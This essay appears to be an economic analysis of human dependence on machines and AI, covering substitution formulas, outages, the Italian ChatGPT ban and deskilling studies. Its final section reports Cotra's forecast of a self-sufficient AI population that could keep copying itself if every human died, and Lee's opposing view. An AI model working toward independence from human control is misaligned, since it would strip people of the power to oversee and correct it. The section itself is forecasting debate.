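Hulten's theorem, under which the same percentage shock to two businesses or industries with equal sales does the same damage, is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the shock gets larger. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) show this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* by comparing the retail chain Walmart with the US electricity industry, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of GDP. If every Walmart closed, most of its customers could shop elsewhere, but a power failure would close many of the other shops too.

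The economist Larry Summers made a similar point in 2013, quoted in Elliott and Jackson's *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025). He imagined economists explaining, after a power failure, that electricity was only 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it could not have shrunk the economy by more than about 3%.

The reasoning fails because shares change during the shock. A large cut is equivalent to a series of small ones, and Hulten's theorem applies to each, using the share at that moment. As electricity gets scarcer, buyers pay so much more for what is left that its share of spending rises sharply, and each further cut does more damage. Baqaee points out that Walmart's share would fall instead because its customers would leave, so each further cut would do less damage.

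The oil shocks of the 1970s show how large the error can be. The price of a barrel of oil rose from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, and spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Multiplying that fall by the 1972 share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%, about 2.6 times as much. The 13% is uncertain, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

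Baqaee and Farhi also simulated the US economy with 88 industries. Retail trade and the oil and gas industry had similar sales, and small shocks to them had similar effects. A large negative shock to oil and gas did much more damage than one to retail trade, partly because nearly every other industry uses oil and gas products directly or indirectly.

The answer depends on whether a shock hits one firm or a whole industry. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries mostly complement each other, while firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. The failure of one AI company might therefore do less damage than one would expect from its sales, and the failure of all of them might do much more.

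### What people could produce without machines

The loss from removing machines can be calculated exactly in a simple model. Suppose an economy has only two inputs, people's work and machines, and the elasticity of substitution between them is always *e*. Machines' share of output, based on their marginal product, is *s*. Then the number of machines drops to a fraction *m* of what it was, while people work the same hours as before. As a fraction of the original level,

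output = [(1 − s) + s × m^((e − 1)/e)]^(e/(e − 1)).

When all the machines are in place, *m* is 1, the bracket equals 1, and output is unchanged. Baqaee and Farhi derive a version for any number of inputs.

If every machine stops, *m* is zero. When *e* is above 1, the power of *m* is positive, so the machine term disappears and leaves

output without machines = (1 − s)^(e/(e − 1)).

For example, if machines produce half of output and *e* is 2, output without them is 0.5² = 0.25 of its old level, a loss of 75%. When *e* is below 1, the power of *m* is negative, so the machine term grows without limit as the machines disappear. The outer power is also negative, so output falls to zero. When *e* is exactly 1, the formula becomes m^s, which is also zero without machines.

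| Elasticity of substitution | Loss if machines' share is 10% | Loss if machines' share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 58% |
| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 41% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 69% | Over 99% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% |

A larger machine share means a larger loss in every row except the last. But when elasticities differ, the economy with the smaller share can lose more. An economy with a machine share of 10% and an elasticity of 1.1 loses 69%, while one with a share of 50% and an elasticity of 5 loses 58%.

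In this table, the loss is never smaller than the machine share. The first machines in a workshop usually add more than later ones, but in a competitive market they all earn what the last one adds, so their earnings understate what would be lost if they all stopped. The only exception is when machines are perfect substitutes for people, because every machine then adds the same amount and the loss equals the share. The loss could be smaller than the share if people worked longer hours after the machines stopped, or if many unemployed people were ready to take over the work.

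Losing most of the machines is more realistic than losing all of them. The next table shows how much output falls when some of them stop, assuming that machines' share is 10%.

| Machines that stop | Share × cut | Loss if e = 2 | Loss if e = 1 | Loss if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 47% |
| 99% | 10% | 17% | 37% | 91% |

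The 47% loss assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which makes both powers in the formula −1. The bracket is then 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.9, so output falls to 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53%, of its old level.

In the first row, all three economies lose about 1%, as Hulten's theorem predicts. After a 90% cut, their losses range from 13% to 47%. A company that lost a tenth of its machines without much trouble could therefore resemble any of the three economies, so short or partial interruptions might reveal little about the effects of a long and complete one.

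### When outsiders own the machines

Trade economists have long asked how much a country would lose if it stopped trading. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found that in a wide class of models the answer depends on only two numbers. One is the home share, the part of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The other is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly imports respond to the cost of trading:

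loss from ending trade = 1 − (home share)^(1/trade elasticity).

In 2000, imports made up 7% of US spending, so the home share was 93%. If the trade elasticity is between 5 and 10, ending trade would have reduced US real income by 0.7% to 1.4%.

The same method works if people buy machine services from outside owners and pay with part of their own output. The home share becomes 1 − *s*. In the simplest of these trade models, the trade elasticity is one less than the elasticity of substitution, so

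people's loss = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/(e − 1)).

If *s* is 50% and *e* is 2, the power is 1 and people lose 50%, compared with 75% under the earlier formula. The machines are equally productive in both cases, and total output falls from 100 to 25 when they stop. If people own the machines, the amount they receive falls from 100 to 25, a loss of 75%. If outsiders own the machines, 50 of the original 100 goes to them, so the amount people receive falls from 50 to 25, a loss of 50%.

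| Elasticity of substitution (machines' share 50%) | Loss if people own the machines | Loss if outsiders own them |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 97% | 94% |

People who own no machines seem less dependent in the right-hand column because they were gaining less from the machines. This agrees with Hirschman's view that dependence equals the gain from an exchange. Their loss equals the machine share when *e* is 2 and is larger than the share when *e* is below 2. When *e* is above 2, their loss is smaller than the share, as it is for a country that imports goods it could make almost as cheaply at home.

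The middle column applies to a country that owns all its machines, or to humanity as a whole, and the right-hand column applies to a country that rents its AI from abroad. Neither column describes everyone within a country, since a family that lives entirely on dividends from the machines would lose all its income in either case.

*Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) applied the trade formula to 40 countries and found that ending trade would cost Brazil 1.5% of its real income, the United States 1.8% and Hungary 8.1%. It used a trade elasticity of 5 for every country, so the countries with the largest import shares necessarily had the largest losses. Ranking countries' losses by machine share would similarly assume that people in every country could replace the machines equally well.

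### One elasticity for the whole economy

Elasticities differ between industries, and averaging them can hide the industries where a stoppage would hurt most. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) estimates the US loss from ending trade at 1.8% in a model with one industry, 4.4% with many industries, and 8.3% when the model also includes trade in parts and materials.

The same could happen with machines. Suppose they produce 10% of output in each of two equally large industries. In office services *e* is 5, so the industry loses 12% of its output without machines. In water treatment *e* is 1.1, so the industry loses 69%. If households always split their spending equally between the two and nobody changes jobs, total output falls by 48%. Using the average *e*, which is about 3, would give a loss of only 15%.

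The loss also depends on how freely people can change jobs. Suppose an office has six employees, and each report takes one person-day to draft and one to check. Three people draft and three check, so they finish three reports a day. Then the drafting software fails, and each drafter works at half speed. If nobody changes jobs, output falls by half, to one and a half reports a day. If one checker moves to drafting, four people draft two reports a day and the other two check them, so output falls by only a third. Baqaee and Farhi show that moving workers in this way greatly reduces the damage, even when tasks can't substitute for each other at all. But the checker has to know how to draft. If the software did something that no employee could do by hand, such as reading thousands of pages in an hour, moving people would help little.

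#### Time to adjust

Moving people and finding new suppliers usually takes time. Elliott and Jackson cite two studies of how shocks spread through supply chains. One found that inputs were complements over three months, meaning that a shortage of one made the others less useful, while the other found that they were weak substitutes over a year. An elasticity estimated from several years of data could therefore badly understate the damage in the first week.

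Elliott and Jackson argue that even a very low elasticity does not capture the first stage of a disruption. During the pandemic, carmakers stopped production because they lacked chips, some of which normally cost a few cents. In a standard model, the price would rise until the remaining chips went to the buyers who valued them most, and a car would cost only slightly more. In practice, contracts fixed many prices and new factories took months or years to build, so production lines stood idle.

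In their model, the short-run loss can be as large as the percentage shortage times the value of all finished products that use the missing input at any stage. Their example is integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion a year. If productivity there drops by 5%, the long-run loss is 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion. The finished goods that contain the circuits are worth around $5 trillion, so the short-run loss is about $250 billion, ten times as much.

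AI could also make up a small share of spending while products worth much more depend on it. Suppose AI services make up 1% of GDP, but products that together make up 20% of GDP each have a step that nobody can do without AI at short notice. If AI stopped completely, GDP could fall by up to 20% at first, even if firms later found ways to restore most of the lost output. The loss would be much smaller if firms could put off the step for a few weeks, as a clinic can with routine scans.

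#### Far from present conditions

A complete stop also takes the economy far outside the range in which economists can estimate elasticities. For trade, the 2018 paper cites the American embargo of the early nineteenth century as a rare case of a country largely cutting itself off, but questions whether it is a good guide to today's economy. The paper adds that demand for imports may be much less elastic when a country has hardly any left. A country that produces no oil, for instance, could give up imported wine more easily than its last shipment of oil.

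Germany's loss of Russian gas tested the two-input formula on a smaller cut. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024) describe a forecast they first published in March 2022, a few months before Russia stopped most of its pipeline deliveries. Their most pessimistic case assumed that Germany had 30% less gas and that the elasticity between gas and everything else was only 0.1. Gas accounted for about 1% of national spending, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 0.3%, while the two-input formula implies 2.3%, or 2.2% of GDP. They rounded their full range of estimates to 0.5% to 3% of GDP. One study financed by a lobby group predicted a fall of almost 13%.

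Geerolf (2023) objected in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* that the method was strongly biased towards small effects. Economists' consensus forecast from spring 2022 was 1.9% too high for the year from July 2022, and the gap reached 3% by the end of that year. This fits the forecast of Bachmann and colleagues better than the predictions of collapse. But the comparison is only approximate, because Germany's gas consumption fell by about 20% rather than 30%, and other events may also have affected the economy.

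If Germany lost all its gas, the same formula would predict that the country would produce nothing, because the elasticity is below 1. That is absurd, since many German firms use little gas and others could switch to oil or coal. An elasticity of 0.1 may be reasonable for a 30% cut, but it can't stay that low as the gas supply falls to zero. For machines, too, a result of 100% in the table may mean only that someone has used an elasticity far outside the range where it holds.

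The machine share can also understate the loss. People can easily replace the first few machines because they start with tasks they still know how to do, but replacing the last ones may require skills that nobody has kept.

### When the share does track dependence

The machine share can be used to estimate the loss from a small cut in machines if only the conditions of Hulten's theorem hold, mainly competitive prices. If 1% of machines stop, an economy with a machine share of 20% loses about twice as much as one with a share of 10%, whatever the elasticities.

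For a larger machine share to mean a larger loss from a complete stop, much more has to stay the same. The table uses the two-input formula to compare the machine share with the loss in total output before and after five changes.

| What changes | Machine share | Loss if all machines stop |
|---|---|---|
| Machines multiply 81-fold while e stays at 2 | 10% → 50% | 19% → 75% |
| Machines multiply tenfold while e stays at 0.5 | 10% → 1% | 100% → 100% |
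| People forget how to do the work, and e falls from 2 to 1.25 | 50% → 50% | 75% → 97% |
| Machines become cheaper but harder to replace, and e falls from 5 to 1.25 | 50% → 30% | 58% → 83% |
| Competition removes profits that had counted as machine output, while e stays at 2 | 52% → 40% | 64% → 64% |

The machine share would work as a warning sign only in the first row. In that case, people could produce the same amount alone both before and after the change, but that amount becomes a smaller fraction of the total as machines add output. The share and the loss therefore rise together, as they do for any constant elasticity above 1.

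In the second row, machines complement people's work. As machines become more plentiful, their price falls so much that their share falls too, as happened with the fifty-cent will, but people still can't produce anything without them. In the third row, the share stays the same while people lose the ability to replace the machines, as when a programmer gradually stops reading the code. In the fourth row, machines get cheaper and have fewer substitutes, so their share falls while dependence rises.

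In the last row, new competitors force a firm to give up the profit it made from charging 25% more than its marginal cost. Wages rise from 48% of its sales to 60%, so the machine share drops from 52% to 40%, but producing without machines is as difficult as before.

A larger machine share therefore indicates greater dependence if people and machines are substitutes, the elasticity between them stays constant, and payments match marginal products. Any comparison must also cover the same group of people, with the same rights to the machines' income and the same time to adjust. Two warehouses that use the same robots and train their staff in the same way might meet these conditions, and so might one industry over a year or two. The conditions are much less likely to hold for AI over a decade, because employers who give AI more of the work may also stop training people who could do that work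 if the AI stopped.

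## What has happened when people had to work without the machines?

Power cuts, cyberattacks and bans have all forced people to work without their usual machines. These interruptions are the closest thing to a direct test of the losses that the two-input formula can only calculate. Most lasted hours or weeks, so they mainly show what people lose before they have time to adjust. Researchers have also given volunteers AI and then taken it away to see what they can still do without it.

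### Power cuts, hacked hospitals and farming without fuel

Customers lose far more from a missing unit of electricity than they normally pay for it. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated the loss to British households and small businesses at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour at peak time on a winter weekday, more than 300 times the wholesale price at the time of around £50. This ratio is very rough, because the estimate is based on how much compensation people said they would want for a power cut, and they gave much lower figures when asked how much they would pay to avoid one.

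A blackout on 28 April 2025 left most of Spain and Portugal without electricity for much of the day. Spain's main employers' federation, an interest group, quickly estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of Spain's annual GDP. One day's output is about 0.27% of a year's, so by that estimate Spain lost over a third of a day's output, even though electricity sales are only a few per cent of GDP. The loss was smaller than it might have been because hospitals had generators and people could put off shopping and paperwork until the next day.

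Hospitals have had longer interruptions when criminals locked their computers and demanded a ransom. The health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay matched attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25%. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died, compared with 3 in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. These deaths, unlike the fall in patient numbers, would not show up in a hospital's revenue.

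The WannaCry attack of May 2017 did less damage. Admissions to the infected English hospitals fell by about 6% that week, and researchers at Imperial College London found no increase in deaths. How well a hospital copes also depends on its neighbours. When an attack disabled a hospital group's computers in San Diego for about a month in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by 35%, and the typical wait there rose by nearly half. Those departments could take some of the patients because their own computers still worked. If the same fault had disabled every hospital in the city, patients would have had no working hospital nearby.

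Farming accounts for about 4% of world GDP and about 1% of US GDP. For food, the best evidence is a model. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how far yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat would fall if a catastrophe destroyed electricity grids and ended the production of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Yields would be 15 to 37% lower in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and 35 to 48% lower once those ran out. They would fall by up to 95% in some regions of Europe and the Americas, but hardly at all in most African countries, where farmers use little fuel or fertiliser.

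The model compares places that use more of these inputs today with places that use less. In effect, it assumes that farmers in Iowa could switch to the hand tools, working animals and know-how of farmers who have never had tractors, so the early losses would probably be worse than the estimates. But about a third of the world's crop calories go to animal feed, and people could eat some of that grain instead.

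Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021, which left farmers with less of one industrial input. The government dropped the ban within months, but rice production in 2022 was roughly 40% lower than the year before. Shortages of fuel and foreign currency also contributed to the fall.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Two research teams studied the effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Both compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same period. For example, if activity had fallen by 8% in Italy and by 2% elsewhere, they would have attributed the 6-percentage-point difference to the ban.

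*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant change in developers' overall output, but *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 6.4%.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
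| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure | Whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub that day | Number of contributions each week |
| Effect on all developers | Not significant | 6.4% fall |
| Effect on the less experienced | Small rise | 15.2% fall |

Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had opened an account in 2017 or later as less experienced. On an average day about 23% of these users did something productive on GitHub, and the ban raised that figure by about 2 percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing less experienced users down with errors they could not spot, or it may simply have distracted them. The ban did seem to hinder one routine job, closing issues such as bug reports. The share of Italian users who closed an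 issue on a given day fell by almost a third.

Bonabi and colleagues defined novices more narrowly, as the quarter of users with the newest accounts. These novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, whereas the output of more experienced developers did not change significantly. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

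The length of the period studied cannot be the only reason for the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days is too short to judge software projects, but they found about the same fall in the first week alone as in the whole month. The measure cannot be the only reason either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted contributions instead of recording only whether there were any. The choice of comparison countries, the definition of a novice and the single week that Kreitmeir and Raschky used as a baseline could all have contributed. Until someone runs both analyses on the same data, it is unclear whether the ban helped or hurt beginners.

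The ban was also easy to get around. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped in the days after the ban began. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, still worked in Italy. However, Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls whether or not Copilot supported a project's programming language, which suggests that few developers switched to it.

An average for all developers also understates the loss to those who used ChatGPT. If only a third of developers used it and the rest were unaffected, an overall fall of 6.4% means an average fall of about 19% among users.

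Neither result is a good guide to what a ban would do in 2026. In early 2023 ChatGPT answered questions in a chat window, and research cited by Kreitmeir and Raschky found errors in 52% of its answers to programming questions. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents. Losing a system that writes most of the code would disrupt their work much more than losing an unreliable chatbot for a month.

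### Four days, and one morning

More recent evidence covers better models but doesn't measure output. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to give up language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher. They wrote 200 diary entries in total, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

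Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. One worked overtime, while others accepted lower quality or put tasks off until the study was over. One student would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. But some participants got better help from other people than they usually got from a model, and several understood their own work more clearly. Everyone knew that AI would be back on the fifth day, so waiting was often the easiest substitute, but it would not have worked if they had lost AI for a year.

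A laboratory experiment with 71 American undergraduates examined a more sudden loss. Some students had no AI, some had ChatGPT throughout, and some expected to have it but lost it to a staged technical fault. Those who lost it wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it. The researchers then offered the students deliberately wrong answers from a supposedly advanced AI model, and those who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept them.

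These are preliminary results from small groups. But the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the difference probably came from the disruption rather than a lack of ability. An unexpected outage can therefore make people perform worse than if they had planned to work alone.

Real outages affected far more people on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of each other. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for about 34 minutes, and a second period of errors followed. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed a failure at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies using the centre. No public evidence showed that all three outages had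 the same cause.

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints in the United States and 2,800 in India about a ChatGPT outage. These figures show that many people noticed the outage, but they don't measure how much work was lost. Someone whose work was briefly delayed may have complained just as quickly as someone who missed a deadline.

Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. This matters because the easiest substitute for one AI service is usually another. One participant in the Korean study would rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask a person. Switching to Grok would not have helped much on 3 September, although Google's Gemini largely kept working. A company that pays for several AI services may be less protected than it thinks if those services rely on the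 same computing centre.

### Why a short outage can mislead in both directions

Suppose two firms each use AI to translate 100 documents a day, and the AI permanently stops working. One firm's staff used to translate by hand, but nobody at the other firm has ever learned how.

| Loss of output | First day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff used to translate by hand | 60% | 30% | 15% |
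| Staff never learned to translate | 60% | 90% | 75% |

On the first day, both firms can send out some documents that the AI finished the night before, so they lose the same amount. After that, the firm with experienced staff recovers as they get back into practice and it hires more translators, while the other firm runs out of finished documents and has to train people from the beginning. A one-day outage would therefore overstate the lasting loss at the firm with experienced staff and understate it at the other.

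If the AI came back after one day, both firms might catch up by working on Saturday. Their output for the week would then be unchanged and the outage would not appear in quarterly GDP, even though the staff had given up a day off.

### Lost help, lost skill and skill never learned

Whether a long stoppage gets easier or harder depends partly on what people can still do without the machines. That may differ between a translator with years of experience and one who has just started.

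| Pages a day | Experienced translator | New translator |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before using AI | 6 | 0 |
| With AI | 10 | 9 |
| Unaided, after two years with AI | 5 | 2 |
| Unaided, if they had worked without AI for those two years | 6 | 5 |

If the AI stops, the experienced translator drops from 10 pages a day to 5. Four of the five lost pages came from the AI's help, since the translator originally produced 6 without it. The fifth is due to lost skill. The new translator drops from 9 pages to 2 but has not lost any skill, because they had not built any before using the AI. The harm is that they missed the practice that would have added 3 pages a day. To separate these effects, researchers need to test people unaided before and after they use AI, and compare them with people who practised without it.

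In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who, like the new translator, were still learning a skill. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a package of code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

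Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people would need if they lost access to AI and had to work with code they had not written.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been more skilled or curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it could not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

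*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved problems with or without the AI model GPT-5. The AI group then lost access to the model without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

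| Final three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test without AI at the start. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

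That first test also lets us compare people with their own earlier level. Participants who never had AI solved about the same share of problems at the end as at the start. Those who said they had used AI mainly to get answers did 11 points worse. This looks like the experienced translator's lost page, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the drop.

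Many people may also have just stopped trying once the AI was gone, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. A loss of effort would still matter in a real outage, but effort can recover much faster than skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know how long the effect lasts.

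AI can also leave people better able to work alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the typical spread between people. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than students who had no AI, but those whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.

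The amount of AI use is a poor guide to lost skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took logic puzzle tests without AI before and after a period when they could ask it for help. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help had no measurable effect on their improvement once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability.

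### Endoscopists and pilots

Brief experiments with volunteers cannot show what happens to professionals who use a machine every day. The best-known evidence about such professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

A Polish study published in 2025 looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the doctors found adenomas, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. If the rate fell because the doctors had become less attentive, this would be a clear case of people doing worse without AI than they did before it was introduced. But the study was observational, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence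 in Colonoscopy*, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 colonoscopies, done before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after they lost it.

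| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, they found growths at a higher overall rate than at the start, largely because the doctors who found growths more often did a bigger share of the examinations in that phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, the rate had hardly changed. Neither group became measurably worse. The trial was too small to rule out a fall of about 4 percentage points for all the doctors together, but a fall of 6 points, as in Poland, is hard to reconcile with its results.

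The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The Norwegian doctors did not count small growths, which are the easiest to miss and may be where attention slips first. Each Norwegian doctor also did only about 70 to 310 examinations with AI, and knew that the researchers were watching. The studies do not settle whether months of AI use harm experienced doctors, and neither can show what happens after ten years or to doctors who train with AI from the start.

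Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this pattern holds for AI, people who stop practising may keep the physical routine of a job longer than the judgement it requires. The study was small, and without earlier tests of the same pilots it could not measure how much skill each had lost.

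### Measuring fallback capacity

Fallback capacity is what people could produce without the machines, using the skills, tools, stocks and organisation they have. As a share of normal output, it is 100% minus the percentage lost by removing the machines. Skill tests measure only part of it, because even a doctor who knows how to work from paper records can't do so without the records.

Suppose a town's waterworks loses its control software. To run everything by hand, it would need 20 trained operators and 50 manual valves, but it has only 8 operators and 40 valves. If operators cannot make up for missing valves or the reverse,

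fallback capacity = the smaller of 8 ÷ 20 and 40 ÷ 50 = 40%.

Training 8 more operators would raise fallback capacity from 40% to 80%. Beyond that, more training would help only if the town also bought valves. If the training takes three months, capacity is 40% in the first week and could reach 80% after three months, provided the chemicals last that long. Any capacity figure should therefore state when it applies. A survey that asked only whether staff knew how to run the plant by hand would miss these limits.

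The size of the group matters too. The town might borrow operators from the next one, as the San Diego hospitals relied on their neighbours, but it couldn't if the same software had failed everywhere. If each town's fallback capacity included operators it could borrow, adding up the towns would count the same people several times.

An institution can relearn a skill it has lost if somebody else has kept it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary, and started again in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks. It could learn from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it.

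Output statistics would not have shown the loss, because the experienced translator delivers 10 pages a day with AI whether they could manage 6 or 5 without it. Fan finds the same gap in AI companies' data, which cover millions of conversations but do not show whether users could do the work alone. Tests that linked people's use of AI to how well they later worked without it would fill part of that gap.

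The national accounts subtract the wear on machines, buildings and software, but they do not count workers' skills as an asset, so they record no loss when those skills fade. Measured output may even rise. If trainees spend a tenth of their time practising without AI and produce nothing to sell while they do, a firm that cancels the practice gets about 11% more output from them. The accounts would record this as higher productivity, and the firm might not notice the missing skills until the AI stopped.

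## Could production continue without people?

The owners of machines also depend on people. In Emerson's terms, people have power over the owners only to the extent of that dependence. The simplest measure of it is how much output would fall if people stopped working and the machines kept running without them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR describes three thresholds for a sector such as farming or finance. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce any output. It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person paired with a computer can do no better than agree with all of its moves.

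Suppose people and machines together produce 100 units in some sector, and people alone could produce 10.

| | Machines alone produce | Loss from removing machines | Loss from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Just past adequacy | 1 | 90% | 99% |
| Just past parity | 11 | 90% | 89% |
| Cotra's "full automation" | 76 | 90% | 24% |
| Past supremacy | 105 | 90% | None (output rises by 5%) |

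The fourth row uses Cotra's definition of full automation in AI research, under which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the 25% threshold is arbitrary.

Machines reach parity here when they alone can produce barely a tenth of the joint output, because people alone produce so little. Machines can even reach parity without improving. If people lost their old skills and could produce only 5 units alone, machines would pass parity at 6 units instead of 11.

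Cotra argues that at any point in history, removing people would have eliminated 100% of output in every major sector. If nobody could do any farm work today, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and people would starve, as they would have in the year 1000. The claim is hard to dispute for lasting production, but the size of the loss depends on how long people have been away, since a solar farm can run for weeks without staff.

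### A self-sufficient AI population

A sector can meet the adequacy milestone and still depend on people in other sectors. A farm run entirely by robots would stop if human refinery workers no longer supplied its fuel. Cotra therefore defines a stricter milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, in another Planned Obsolescence post. This is a set of AI systems and supporting chips, power stations, factories and robots that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

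At first the AI systems might make room for more copies by writing more efficient software. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and build power stations, while repairing everything they already had. Self-sufficiency depends on where companies have installed AI as well as on what it can do. AI that could run power stations would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them all and it had no robots there. Cotra does not expect a long delay between AI being able to do this work and companies installing it, because chipmakers and AI companies would hurry to automate their own operations. In early 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

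Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagrees. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

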